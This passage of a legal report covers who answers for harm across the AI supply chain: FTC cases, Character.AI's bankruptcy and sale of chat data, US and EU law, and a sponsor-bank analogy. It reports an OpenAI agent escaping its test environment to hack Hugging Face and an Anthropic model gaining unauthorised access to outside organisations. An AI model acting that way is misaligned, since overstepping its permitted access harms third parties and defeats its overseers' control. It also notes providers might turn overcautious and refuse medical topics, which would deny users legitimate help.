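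Two Republican commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, then became the agency's chair, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. According to Inside Privacy, the agency concluded that the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers. The agency was following a White House plan to review past FTC orders for undue burdens on AI. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the decision as a move away from cases based mainly on speculation about how customers might misuse a tool.

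There is a reasonable argument for the reversal, since almost any writing tool can produce a fake review and the FTC's theory could have covered a general chatbot that nobody designed for deception. But Rytr had built and sold a feature specifically for reviews, so the case against it was stronger than most. If the FTC will not hold Rytr responsible for what its customers might post, it is unlikely to pursue the provider of the model behind such a tool on the same theory. The DoNotPay order remains a better guide to current policy. Wiggin and Dana quote the FTC's promise to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

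Both companies were probably wrappers, at least in part, because press accounts and reviews from the time linked their products to OpenAI's models. The FTC's cases did not depend on this, and neither order imposed any duty on a model provider.

| Case | Company targeted | Whose model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Google, as supplier; Character Technologies | Character Technologies' own | Judge let most claims proceed; parties settled |
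| *Mobley* | Workday, as software vendor | Older screening software, probably not a rented model | Judge accepted the agent theory; no finding of discrimination |
| DoNotPay | The company selling the product | Probably rented, at least partly | Settlement with the FTC, including $193,000 |
| Rytr | The company selling the product | Probably rented | Settlement with the FTC, which later set it aside |

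State officials have been more willing to sue over the safety of AI products themselves. In January, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character Technologies over harm to children. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and had misled the public about safety. The suit followed alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's own models and agents. It could establish how much care a provider must take with its technology, but it does not depend on a flaw in a customer's product.

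### What happened when Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

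Character.AI told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure but that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to Adams's declaration, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month.

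By the time it failed, Character Technologies had also become much more like a wrapper company. In August 2024 it announced that it would make more use of other companies' models alongside its own. Adams told the court that it had since cut costs by further training models with downloadable weights "rather than developing proprietary foundation models". The developers of those models could not see its users' conversations, so a plaintiff would find it hard to show that they had knowingly helped.

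### Where the bankruptcy leaves people with claims

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with claims then have to seek payment from whatever the company owns, as do its lenders, suppliers and landlords. Any settlement money that Character Technologies still owed when it filed would generally have become another such claim.

The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer gets the app without most of the old company's legal problems, and people harmed before the sale are left to claim a share of the sale price. This usually makes the assets worth more, because few buyers would pay much for an app with an unknown number of lawsuits attached. But the product can stay in use after the company responsible for its past is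 gone.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and models with a bid worth over $32 million, according to Character.ai's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain of Character.ai's legal claims. The winning bid for the app includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two deals would bring in a little under $45 million in cash, which is less than Character.ai's debts even before it pays for the bankruptcy. Injured people are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the case. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

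Some people, especially those who used the app as children, may not yet know they have a claim. A sale order does not always bind people who never had proper notice of it. For this reason, after General Motors went bankrupt, a federal appeals court let some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches pursue the new company. Former Character.AI users could try the same argument, but they would first have to show that the company failed to notify them properly.

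A claimant can also pursue a solvent supplier such as Google, because the pause on lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company. The component and aiding theories are most useful in these cases. The bankrupt wrapper company's indemnity would be worth little to the supplier.

Yotta's federal suit against Evolve failed because the insolvent Synapse was not a defendant. An ordinary injury claim is less likely to fail for this reason. In *Temple v. Synthes* (1990), a patient sued the maker of a device that had broken in his back, but not the doctor or hospital in the same suit. The Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to include everyone who might share the blame.

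A plaintiff might also be able to collect from the company's owners. A company exists partly to protect its shareholders from its debts, and courts set that protection aside only if the owners dominated the company and used it for fraud or another improper purpose. Garcia alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had set up Character Technologies to avoid Google's safety rules, and that the $2.7 billion deal had left behind "a shell of a company". Conway did not decide whether these allegations were true. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the court had power over the founders, and the settlement ended the case without a ruling against them.

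A typical wrapper company would probably leave even less for its victims. Character Technologies had models to sell, but a company that rents its model through an API has only a limited licence to use it, as Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) explain. Baker Donelson warns that in some courts a bankrupt company may be unable to keep such a licence unless the provider cooperates. The provider could demand a high price or refuse, in which case the remaining assets might be little more than a brand, some instructions and the users' conversations.

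### Who gets the conversations?

Users of Character.AI told its characters about their relationships, mental health and sexual fantasies. When consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it told them that "anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). State attorneys general say that the company holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

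Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of states warned the court that any sale would have to address child safety, privacy and chatbots that pose as professionals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found that the company's draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states wanted. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an independent privacy ombudsman, but on 30 October the judge only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The ombudsman was appointed on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

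The company also tried to keep secret who was behind Smirks and Pangs. The judge required disclosure before the bidder could open the auction, and the company named an investment firm, Octave Advisors. By then, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale.

Under the winning deal, adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories move to the new owner so that they can keep using the app. The company says that no accounts of users under 18, or their data, will transfer. That protects only the children the company has identified. Kentucky's complaint alleged that the company's limits on children's chats applied only to users who reported that they were under 18, and the account of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still transfer with the adults' accounts.

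Deleting chats would not necessarily remove them from the models. Character Technologies says it trains models on users' interactions, and models can sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data, and cited earlier FTC orders that required companies to destroy models. In 2022, for example, the FTC ordered WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) to destroy any models it had built with data from young children using its Kurbo app. The same remedy here could remove much of what the buyer is paying for, and so leave less money for people with claims.

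The conversations may also be evidence. If the new owner deletes a child's chats to protect her privacy, her family may lose the best record of the app's responses. A court can order a company to preserve records for a lawsuit, but someone has to request the order before the company deletes them.

### Laws and bills that address the chain

In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president, concluded that both the developers of AI systems and the companies that deploy them should be accountable. It also wanted developers to explain intended uses to deployers, and deployers to report back on what happened in practice. Congress has not passed a general AI liability law, so the main rules so far come from the states.

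California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, which covers the model provider, the wrapper company and the clinic. None of them may argue in court that it is not liable because the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that another company was more to blame. The law does not decide how the companies should share the damages, and it makes no special provision for a company that is bankrupt or abroad.

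Colorado's 2024 AI law goes further in dividing the work between developers and deployers. As enacted, it covers AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Both developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers must also give deployers the information they need to assess the system, and most deployers must manage the risks and carry out assessments. The law would fit Workday and its customers well but would not cover most ordinary chatbots.

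Only the state attorney general can enforce Colorado's 2024 AI act, so it gives a rejected applicant no new right to compensation. It covers companies based elsewhere that do business in Colorado, but it provides no money when a company is insolvent. Legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. By May 2026, Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Because of the delay and the court challenge, the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to companies' current duties.

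The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle one of the questions in Garcia's case. Injured people, states and the federal government could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could affect model providers' current standard terms.

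Liability under the bill would depend heavily on what counts as a substantial modification. A wrapper company that fine-tunes a model has a weaker claim to be a mere deployer than one that adds a paragraph of instructions, yet a paragraph can be enough to remove a safety warning. The bill would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. This would make it easier to sue them, but collecting damages may still require help from a foreign court. Plaintiffs would also recover little from any company that has no assets left.

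A newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and leave stronger state laws in place. The liability rule would put more of the cost on developers of advanced models, which are usually richer than the companies that build on them, so it could help when a wrapper company cannot pay. It would help less if the model came from a foreign developer with no American assets, or if the harm came from a wrapper company's instructions rather than an unintended action by the model.

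The Kumma bear shows how these gaps can combine. If it had injured a child in Florida, the child's parents could have sued FoloToy there, but they would have had to show that the court had power over a company in Singapore. Evidence that FoloToy sold the bear to customers in Florida would have helped them. If they won but FoloToy had no assets in the United States, they would have had to ask a court in Singapore to enforce the judgment. OpenAI would have been easier to bring to court and better able to pay, but the parents would have had to prove that its model was defective or that it had knowingly helped to sell a dangerous toy.

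## How does European law divide the duties?

European law explicitly assigns duties to each type of company in the chain, while American courts still settle most of these questions case by case. The AI Act sets out what model providers, wrapper companies and deployers must do, and regulators enforce it. The revised Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate a person hurt by a defective product, and that person enforces it by suing. But in early December 2026, much of the AI Act's division of duties had not taken effect, and the Directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December.

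### The AI Act's three roles

The Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". The company that develops one and offers it in the EU is the model's provider. A company that builds an AI system and sells it under its own name is that system's provider, even if it rents the model inside. An organisation that uses the system in its work is the deployer. These roles match the model provider, the software company and the clinic in the earlier example. The Act has no separate role for a model host.

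*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues that the division of duties follows the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The model provider controls the training and can foresee general faults, such as a tendency to generate false information. The deployer controls who uses the product, for what, and whether a person checks the results.

Most duties of wrapper companies and deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed fields, such as recruitment and education. The clinic's assistant is probably not high-risk if it only gives general information, but it could be if the software company sold it as a tool for diagnosis. For an ordinary chatbot, the wrapper company's main duty is to make sure people know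 they are talking to an AI.

### What a model provider must tell its customers

Article 53 requires two sets of documents from model providers, according to Better Regulation's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The first, which the provider gives to the authorities if they ask, describes how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The second goes to companies that want to build the model into their own systems and must help them understand what the model can and cannot do.

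Springlex's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* lists the minimum information that a model's provider must give its customers. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, the provider's usage policy and how the model works with other software. It also includes technical details such as the maximum length of inputs and the type and origin of the training data.

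Test results are not on the minimum list for customers. A wrapper company that wants to know how often the model gives wrong answers about medicines could argue that it needs this information to understand the model's limitations. The provider could reply that it has supplied everything on the list, and the Act also lets it protect trade secrets. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model is one of the most powerful.

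The most powerful models are those with "systemic risk", meaning that their faults or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, and must reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers.

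A model provider can report only the incidents it knows about, but neither the Act nor the standard contracts clearly require a wrapper company to tell the provider when a product hurts someone.

### What deployers must do

Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk system to use it as the instructions say and put a competent person in charge of overseeing it. The deployer must also make sure the data it enters is relevant, as far as it controls that data, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That rule would have stopped the homework app described earlier from deleting its records after a day if the app were high-risk, but an app that only helps with essays probably isn't.

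A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell both the wrapper company and the authorities. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately tell the wrapper company, which then has its own duty to report. So for high-risk systems, the Act imposes the reporting duties that providers' contracts mostly leave out.

### How a company becomes a provider without building anything

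A company that did not build a high-risk system can still take on all the duties of its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen.

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

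The last of these could apply to an ordinary employer. Suppose a personnel manager pastes 200 CVs into a general office chatbot and asks it to rank them. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk fields, so the employer may have become the provider of a high-risk system, and has probably never heard of the provider's duties to test and document it.

The original provider then stops being responsible for that system, but it must help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty to help by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider can easily add such a sentence to its terms, and the employer in the example would then have to meet its new duties without that help.

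### When does fine-tuning make a company a model provider?

The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, discussed in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, set a separate test for companies that further train a rented or downloaded model. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only what it changed. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

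Very few wrapper companies will come close to the limit. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and its developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, so the limit is 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. A company that fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/83,000 of the limit.

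Computing power is arguably a poor measure of danger. Research covered earlier found that fine-tuning on a small set of harmless examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and a company could do that with a tiny fraction of the computing power limit. Teichmann reports that other scholars regard the point at which a modifier becomes a provider as one of the Act's largest grey areas. He suggests looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the company has adapted it for a high-risk use.

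An advantage of the European Commission's test is that a company can apply it before starting work. Measuring a change in behaviour would require tests that nobody has agreed on, and a two-person startup might have to run them to find out whether the law applied to it. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission defends the rule as a balance between innovation and regulation, in which not every modification creates a new model. A startup with a high-risk product has to test the finished product anyway.

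That defence fails for products outside the high-risk list. A company that fine-tunes a model for a companion chatbot and accidentally weakens its safeguards is usually below the computing limit and outside the high-risk rules, so nobody has a specific duty under the Act to test the model again. The guidelines call the one-third limit indicative, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

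The test for "substantial modification" of a high-risk system is different and vaguer. It depends on whether the original provider had planned for the change, and whether the change affects the system's compliance or purpose. Whether a new system prompt counts as a substantial modification could therefore depend on what the provider wrote in its documentation.

### Can a small firm get the information it needs?

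A wrapper company that sells a high-risk system has to show that the whole system is accurate and safe, including the part it rents. Article 25 of the AI Act therefore requires it to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes this as the Act's general rule on cooperation, but says that real value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's roles suggest.

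The Act requires an agreement but doesn't say what happens if the supplier offers too little. This is a weakness because a small firm usually has to accept its supplier's standard terms.

The EU strengthened these rules in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation added AI models to the list of supplies that an agreement must cover, which removes any doubt that the rule applies to model providers. It also made breaches punishable by fines. But both sides have a duty to agree, so an authority could in principle fine the small firm for lacking terms that its supplier refused to give.

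Small firms have two other forms of help. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. And since the summer, a company that builds on a model can complain if it thinks the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Complaining carries some risk, because the provider can close the company's account and may easily guess who complained. The channel is more useful if the AI Office treats several similar complaints as a reason to investigate the provider.

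*Regulating AI Agents* argues that AI agents will make the problem worse. An agent carries out long tasks using outside tools, so its behaviour depends on much more than the model's documentation can describe. The paper concludes that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that duties to disclose are not enough when responsibility is so scattered. This seems right about documentation. But fixed roles let an authority know from the start which company must answer its questions, a benefit that a more flexible scheme might lose.

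### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement also covers Articles 25 and 26, so the rules on rebranding, supplier agreements and deployers are law but do not yet apply.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | February 2025, with new bans on AI-made child abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent from 2 December 2026 |
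| Model providers' duties (Articles 53 and 55) | August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling some AI content | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for the hidden marks in older systems' output |
| High-risk systems in the listed fields, including recruitment | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
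| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2026 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Replacing the model inside it might count as a significant change, and a wrapper company that wants to avoid the rules would then have a reason to keep an old model.

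### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order changes. It can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also require a provider to take a model off the market, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

The AI Office's only known enforcement so far has been to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. MLex reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and covered safety, security and training.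 In March, before the Office could compel providers to answer, one of its officials said the larger ones were hesitant to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026).

The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the Office acted because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Whether the Act applies at all is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether it covers models that escape during testing, since many of its duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market. Neither incident involved a wrapper company's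 product, so the outcome may be a poor guide to how the Office would treat a fault that reached the public through one.

A small staff may limit what the Office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request.

Supervision of the chain is also split, as it was for Synapse's partner banks. The AI Office supervises all model providers, but it supervises an AI system only if the same company or group also made the model, or if the system belongs to a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise nearly all wrapper companies and their customers. The AI Act partly makes up for this split, since a national authority that cannot get information about a model can ask the AI Office for it. But only eight of the 27 member states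 had named a single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites.

### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act's fines go to public budgets. People seeking compensation have to use other laws. For physical injuries, the main one is the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the new Directive, software is a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful.

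A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, its intended users, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold.

The injured person can sue both the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component. The Directive's definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs in order to work, so it probably covers a model that a product reaches through an API, though no court has decided this yet. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. In the clinic example, a model provider could use this defence if the software company had deleted a warning.

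If both companies are liable, their liability is joint, so the injured person can collect the full amount from either. The company that paid can then try to recover a share from the other, under national law and their contract. A contract cannot reduce what the injured person receives, but a provider's liability cap or indemnity may determine which company ultimately bears the loss.

The Directive protects small software suppliers by letting a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover compensation from them if their component was defective. This doesn't help the small company behind most products built on rented models, because it buys the software.

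Three rules make it easier for claimants to prove their case. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

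These rules would matter a great deal to someone hurt by an AI product, because that person cannot inspect the model. They also link the two laws, since a failure to meet the AI Act's safety requirements could help the injured person win their case.

The Directive generally does not cover deployers. A clinic or employer that uses a product is not its manufacturer unless it has substantially modified the product. The deployer may still be liable under ordinary national law, where the injured person usually has to prove carelessness.

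### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a 12-person firm uses a rented model to build a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. An employer interviews only people who score above 60. A well-qualified applicant gets 41 because the tool treats the two years she spent caring for a child as missing experience. She loses a job that would have paid €45,000 a year.

| | Main duties in December 2026 | Added from 2 December 2027 |
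|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Give the firm the Article 53 documents; assess systemic risks if the model is powerful enough | Agree in writing on information and access for the firm |
| The firm | Support its staff's understanding of AI | Manage risks, check data and accuracy, write instructions, provide for human oversight and logs, monitor the tool, report serious incidents |
| Employer | Support its staff's understanding of AI | Follow the instructions, oversee the tool, keep logs, tell workers and applicants about it, report serious incidents |

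The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for employment tools, as National Law Review notes, so today neither the firm nor the employer has broken them. From December 2027, if the tool falls under the new rules, the firm would be most clearly at fault. More women than men take time off to care for children, and a test comparing similar CVs with and without a gap would have found the problem. But the firm certifies its own tool, so no outsider has to check that it ran such a test.

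The employer would also be at fault if nobody there could overrule the score. The model provider may have done everything the Act requires, because it did not choose to use the model to rank people and may not have known about that use.

An authority could fine the firm, but none of the money would go to the applicant. For small companies, the fine is capped at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €30,000.

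The Product Liability Directive may give her nothing either. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. Its preamble rules out claims based only on financial loss or discrimination. She could claim lost wages if they resulted from an injury, but not if they resulted only from being denied the job. If the rejection had made her clinically depressed, she would have an argument, though a court might doubt that people expect a scoring tool to keep them safe.

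Her best claim is probably against the employer under EU equality law. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. She may not know such facts, because applicants rarely see each other's scores.

Data protection law might apply to the firm itself. It restricts important decisions that are fully automated and allows compensation for breaches. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a score that determines who gets an interview. This resembles the argument against Workday in the United States, although a firm that processes applications only on the employer's instructions is harder to sue than SCHUFA, which ran its own scoring business.

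In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims like hers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The applicant therefore has fewer legal tools for proving her case than someone with a physical injury, although both depend on evidence stored on a company's computers.

### A burned cook

Suppose a small company sells an electric pressure cooker with a voice assistant that runs on a rented model. A customer asks the assistant to finish quickly, and it releases the lid while the pot is still under pressure. She is badly scalded, and her losses come to €300,000. The company has €100,000 left and no insurance.

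Under the AI Act, the company is the provider of the assistant and the customer is a private user with no duties. The assistant would probably count as high-risk because it controls the pressure in the cooker, which is a regulated product, but the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until August 2028. General product safety law already applies to the cooker.

The Product Liability Directive helps her much more than it helped the applicant, as long as the company put this cooker on the market after 9 December 2026. A lid that opens under pressure is an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect. She would win against the company without having to explain how a language model works, but she could collect only €100,000.

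Whether she gets the rest depends on her claim against the model provider. She would argue that the model was a defective component because it gave a dangerous command. The provider would blame the product's design, because no sensible engineer would let a language model open a pressurised lid without a mechanical lock. If the court accepts that defence, she loses €200,000.

If it finds the model defective as well, she can collect the full €300,000 from the provider. The provider could then pursue the company, but would still bear at least €200,000 of the loss.

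The result could change if the assistant had only given advice, such as telling the customer that she could safely open the lid of an ordinary cooker by hand. The Directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied the same idea to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, even though a reader who followed the advice was hurt. A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is no different from the newspaper's advice. An injured person could reply that the answer came from software, which the Directive covers, and that the software was unsafe. The patient with the two medicines would face much the same question in Europe as in Florida.

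The Directive deals with distant sellers better than American law does. If the cooker's manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue the company that imported it or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she may be able to sue the business that stored and shipped the cooker. A shop can also be liable if it fails to tell her within a month who supplied the cooker. The parents of a European child injured by a toy like Kumma would therefore have less need to pursue a company in Singapore. If every liable company is insolvent, member states may pay victims from a compensation scheme, but they don't have to set one up.

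All this depends on national law, because a directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws. They have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany's cabinet, for example, adopted its bill only in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, the customer generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Her court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as it could, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

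## Should model providers have to answer as sponsor banks do?

When a wrapper company harms someone and cannot pay, both American and European law can leave the injured person bearing part of the loss. One response would be to treat model providers like sponsor banks. A provider could still delegate compliance work to its customers by contract, but a regulator could hold the provider responsible if a product built on its model broke the law.

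Giving model providers exactly the same duties as sponsor banks would help injured people less than it might seem, because the orders against Evolve and Lineage did not require either bank to compensate anyone. Lawmakers would still have to decide who pays for the harm those duties don't prevent.

### The case for making the provider answer

Few companies can do what a leading model provider does, which gives providers power over even large customers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026) drew on a roundtable that included JPMorgan Chase, PNC and Anthropic. It says nearly all financial institutions now rely on a handful of cloud companies and foundation model developers, and that banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere". If a bank cannot make a provider hand over its test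 results, a two-person software company is unlikely to succeed, but a regulator might.

A regulator would also know where to find the providers, and the association argues that they are few enough to supervise. Nobody has a list of wrapper companies, and some, like FoloToy, are on another continent.

A fault in one model can also appear in every product that uses it, so Barrett and colleagues tell developers to look for errors that could occur together across several high-stakes uses. The provider can usually correct such an error for everybody at once.

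Leading providers also nearly meet Shavell's conditions for making a second company liable, since they have assets at stake and some control over their customers. Their control is incomplete because they can stop a product but usually cannot redesign it.

### Right answers and judgment calls

An examiner can check whether a pooled account holds the $1,000 it should without ever meeting the customers. Most of what a language model writes is harder to judge. A paragraph about the largest safe dose of a painkiller helps a nurse but could also help someone planning an overdose. To guarantee that every answer was safe, a provider would need to know who was reading it, and it usually doesn't.

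Norhashim, in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, describes how companies, officials and academics in Singapore discussed whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. The case for the second is stronger if the developer's design choices strongly affect the finished product and only the developer knows about the flaws. Another suggestion was that a developer resembles a university, which educates its graduates but does not answer for what they do later.

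None of these comparisons fits a whole product. If the clinic's assistant gives a wrong answer about two medicines because of how the provider trained the model, the model is a faulty component. If the wrapper company deleted a warning, the model is closer to a raw material that the company used badly.

Some of a sponsor bank's duties also depend on judgment. A $9,000 cash deposit might come from selling a car or drugs. The bank does not have to prove which before it reports a suspicion, but it needs a reasonable system for noticing and following up unusual payments. A regulator could similarly ask whether a model provider knows which of its customers make products for children, whether it follows up complaints, and how quickly it tells customers about a fault. An examiner could check all of this without deciding whether each of the model's replies was harmful.

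This part of the comparison therefore works better than the ledger suggests, but it also means that providers could become overcautious, as banks can. A bank that fears penalties may report almost everything or close the accounts of whole groups of customers. A provider with the same fear might refuse to discuss medicines at all.

### Licences and examiners

A bank's responsibility for its partners is enforceable because examiners inspect the bank and it can lose its charter. In the United States, model providers generally face neither such inspections nor the loss of a license, and the EU's AI Office does not supervise most of the products built on their models.

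Examiners found serious weaknesses at Evolve well before the freeze, but they still did not protect its customers. A law that gave model providers a bank's duties without anyone to inspect them would probably work even worse. Each of the three main bills before Congress would create a regulator for the most advanced AI. That regulator could inspect model providers, but it would need staff who understand both models and the products built on them.

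### Who depends on whom

Refusing a partner or ending a contract was expensive for a small sponsor bank that relied on its partners' deposits. A leading model provider depends little on most of its customers, so it can turn down a careless toymaker without losing much revenue.

That independence makes the provider a better gatekeeper because it can be strict without risking its own survival. It also makes the provider more dangerous, since it can treat customers unfairly and lose little business. It may neglect a small customer because checking a product properly could cost more than the customer pays. Suppose a review takes ten hours and costs the provider $1,500. For the wrapper company described earlier, which pays $20,000 a month, that is less than 1 percent of a year's fees. For a student who pays $20 a month, it is more than six times a year's fees.

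### The way around the gate

An app needs a sponsor bank to lawfully offer deposit accounts, but a toymaker can still download an open-source model if every model provider refuses to serve it. Norhashim reports the same concern from the Singapore roundtable, where participants thought rules aimed at large gatekeepers would be less effective for open-source models.

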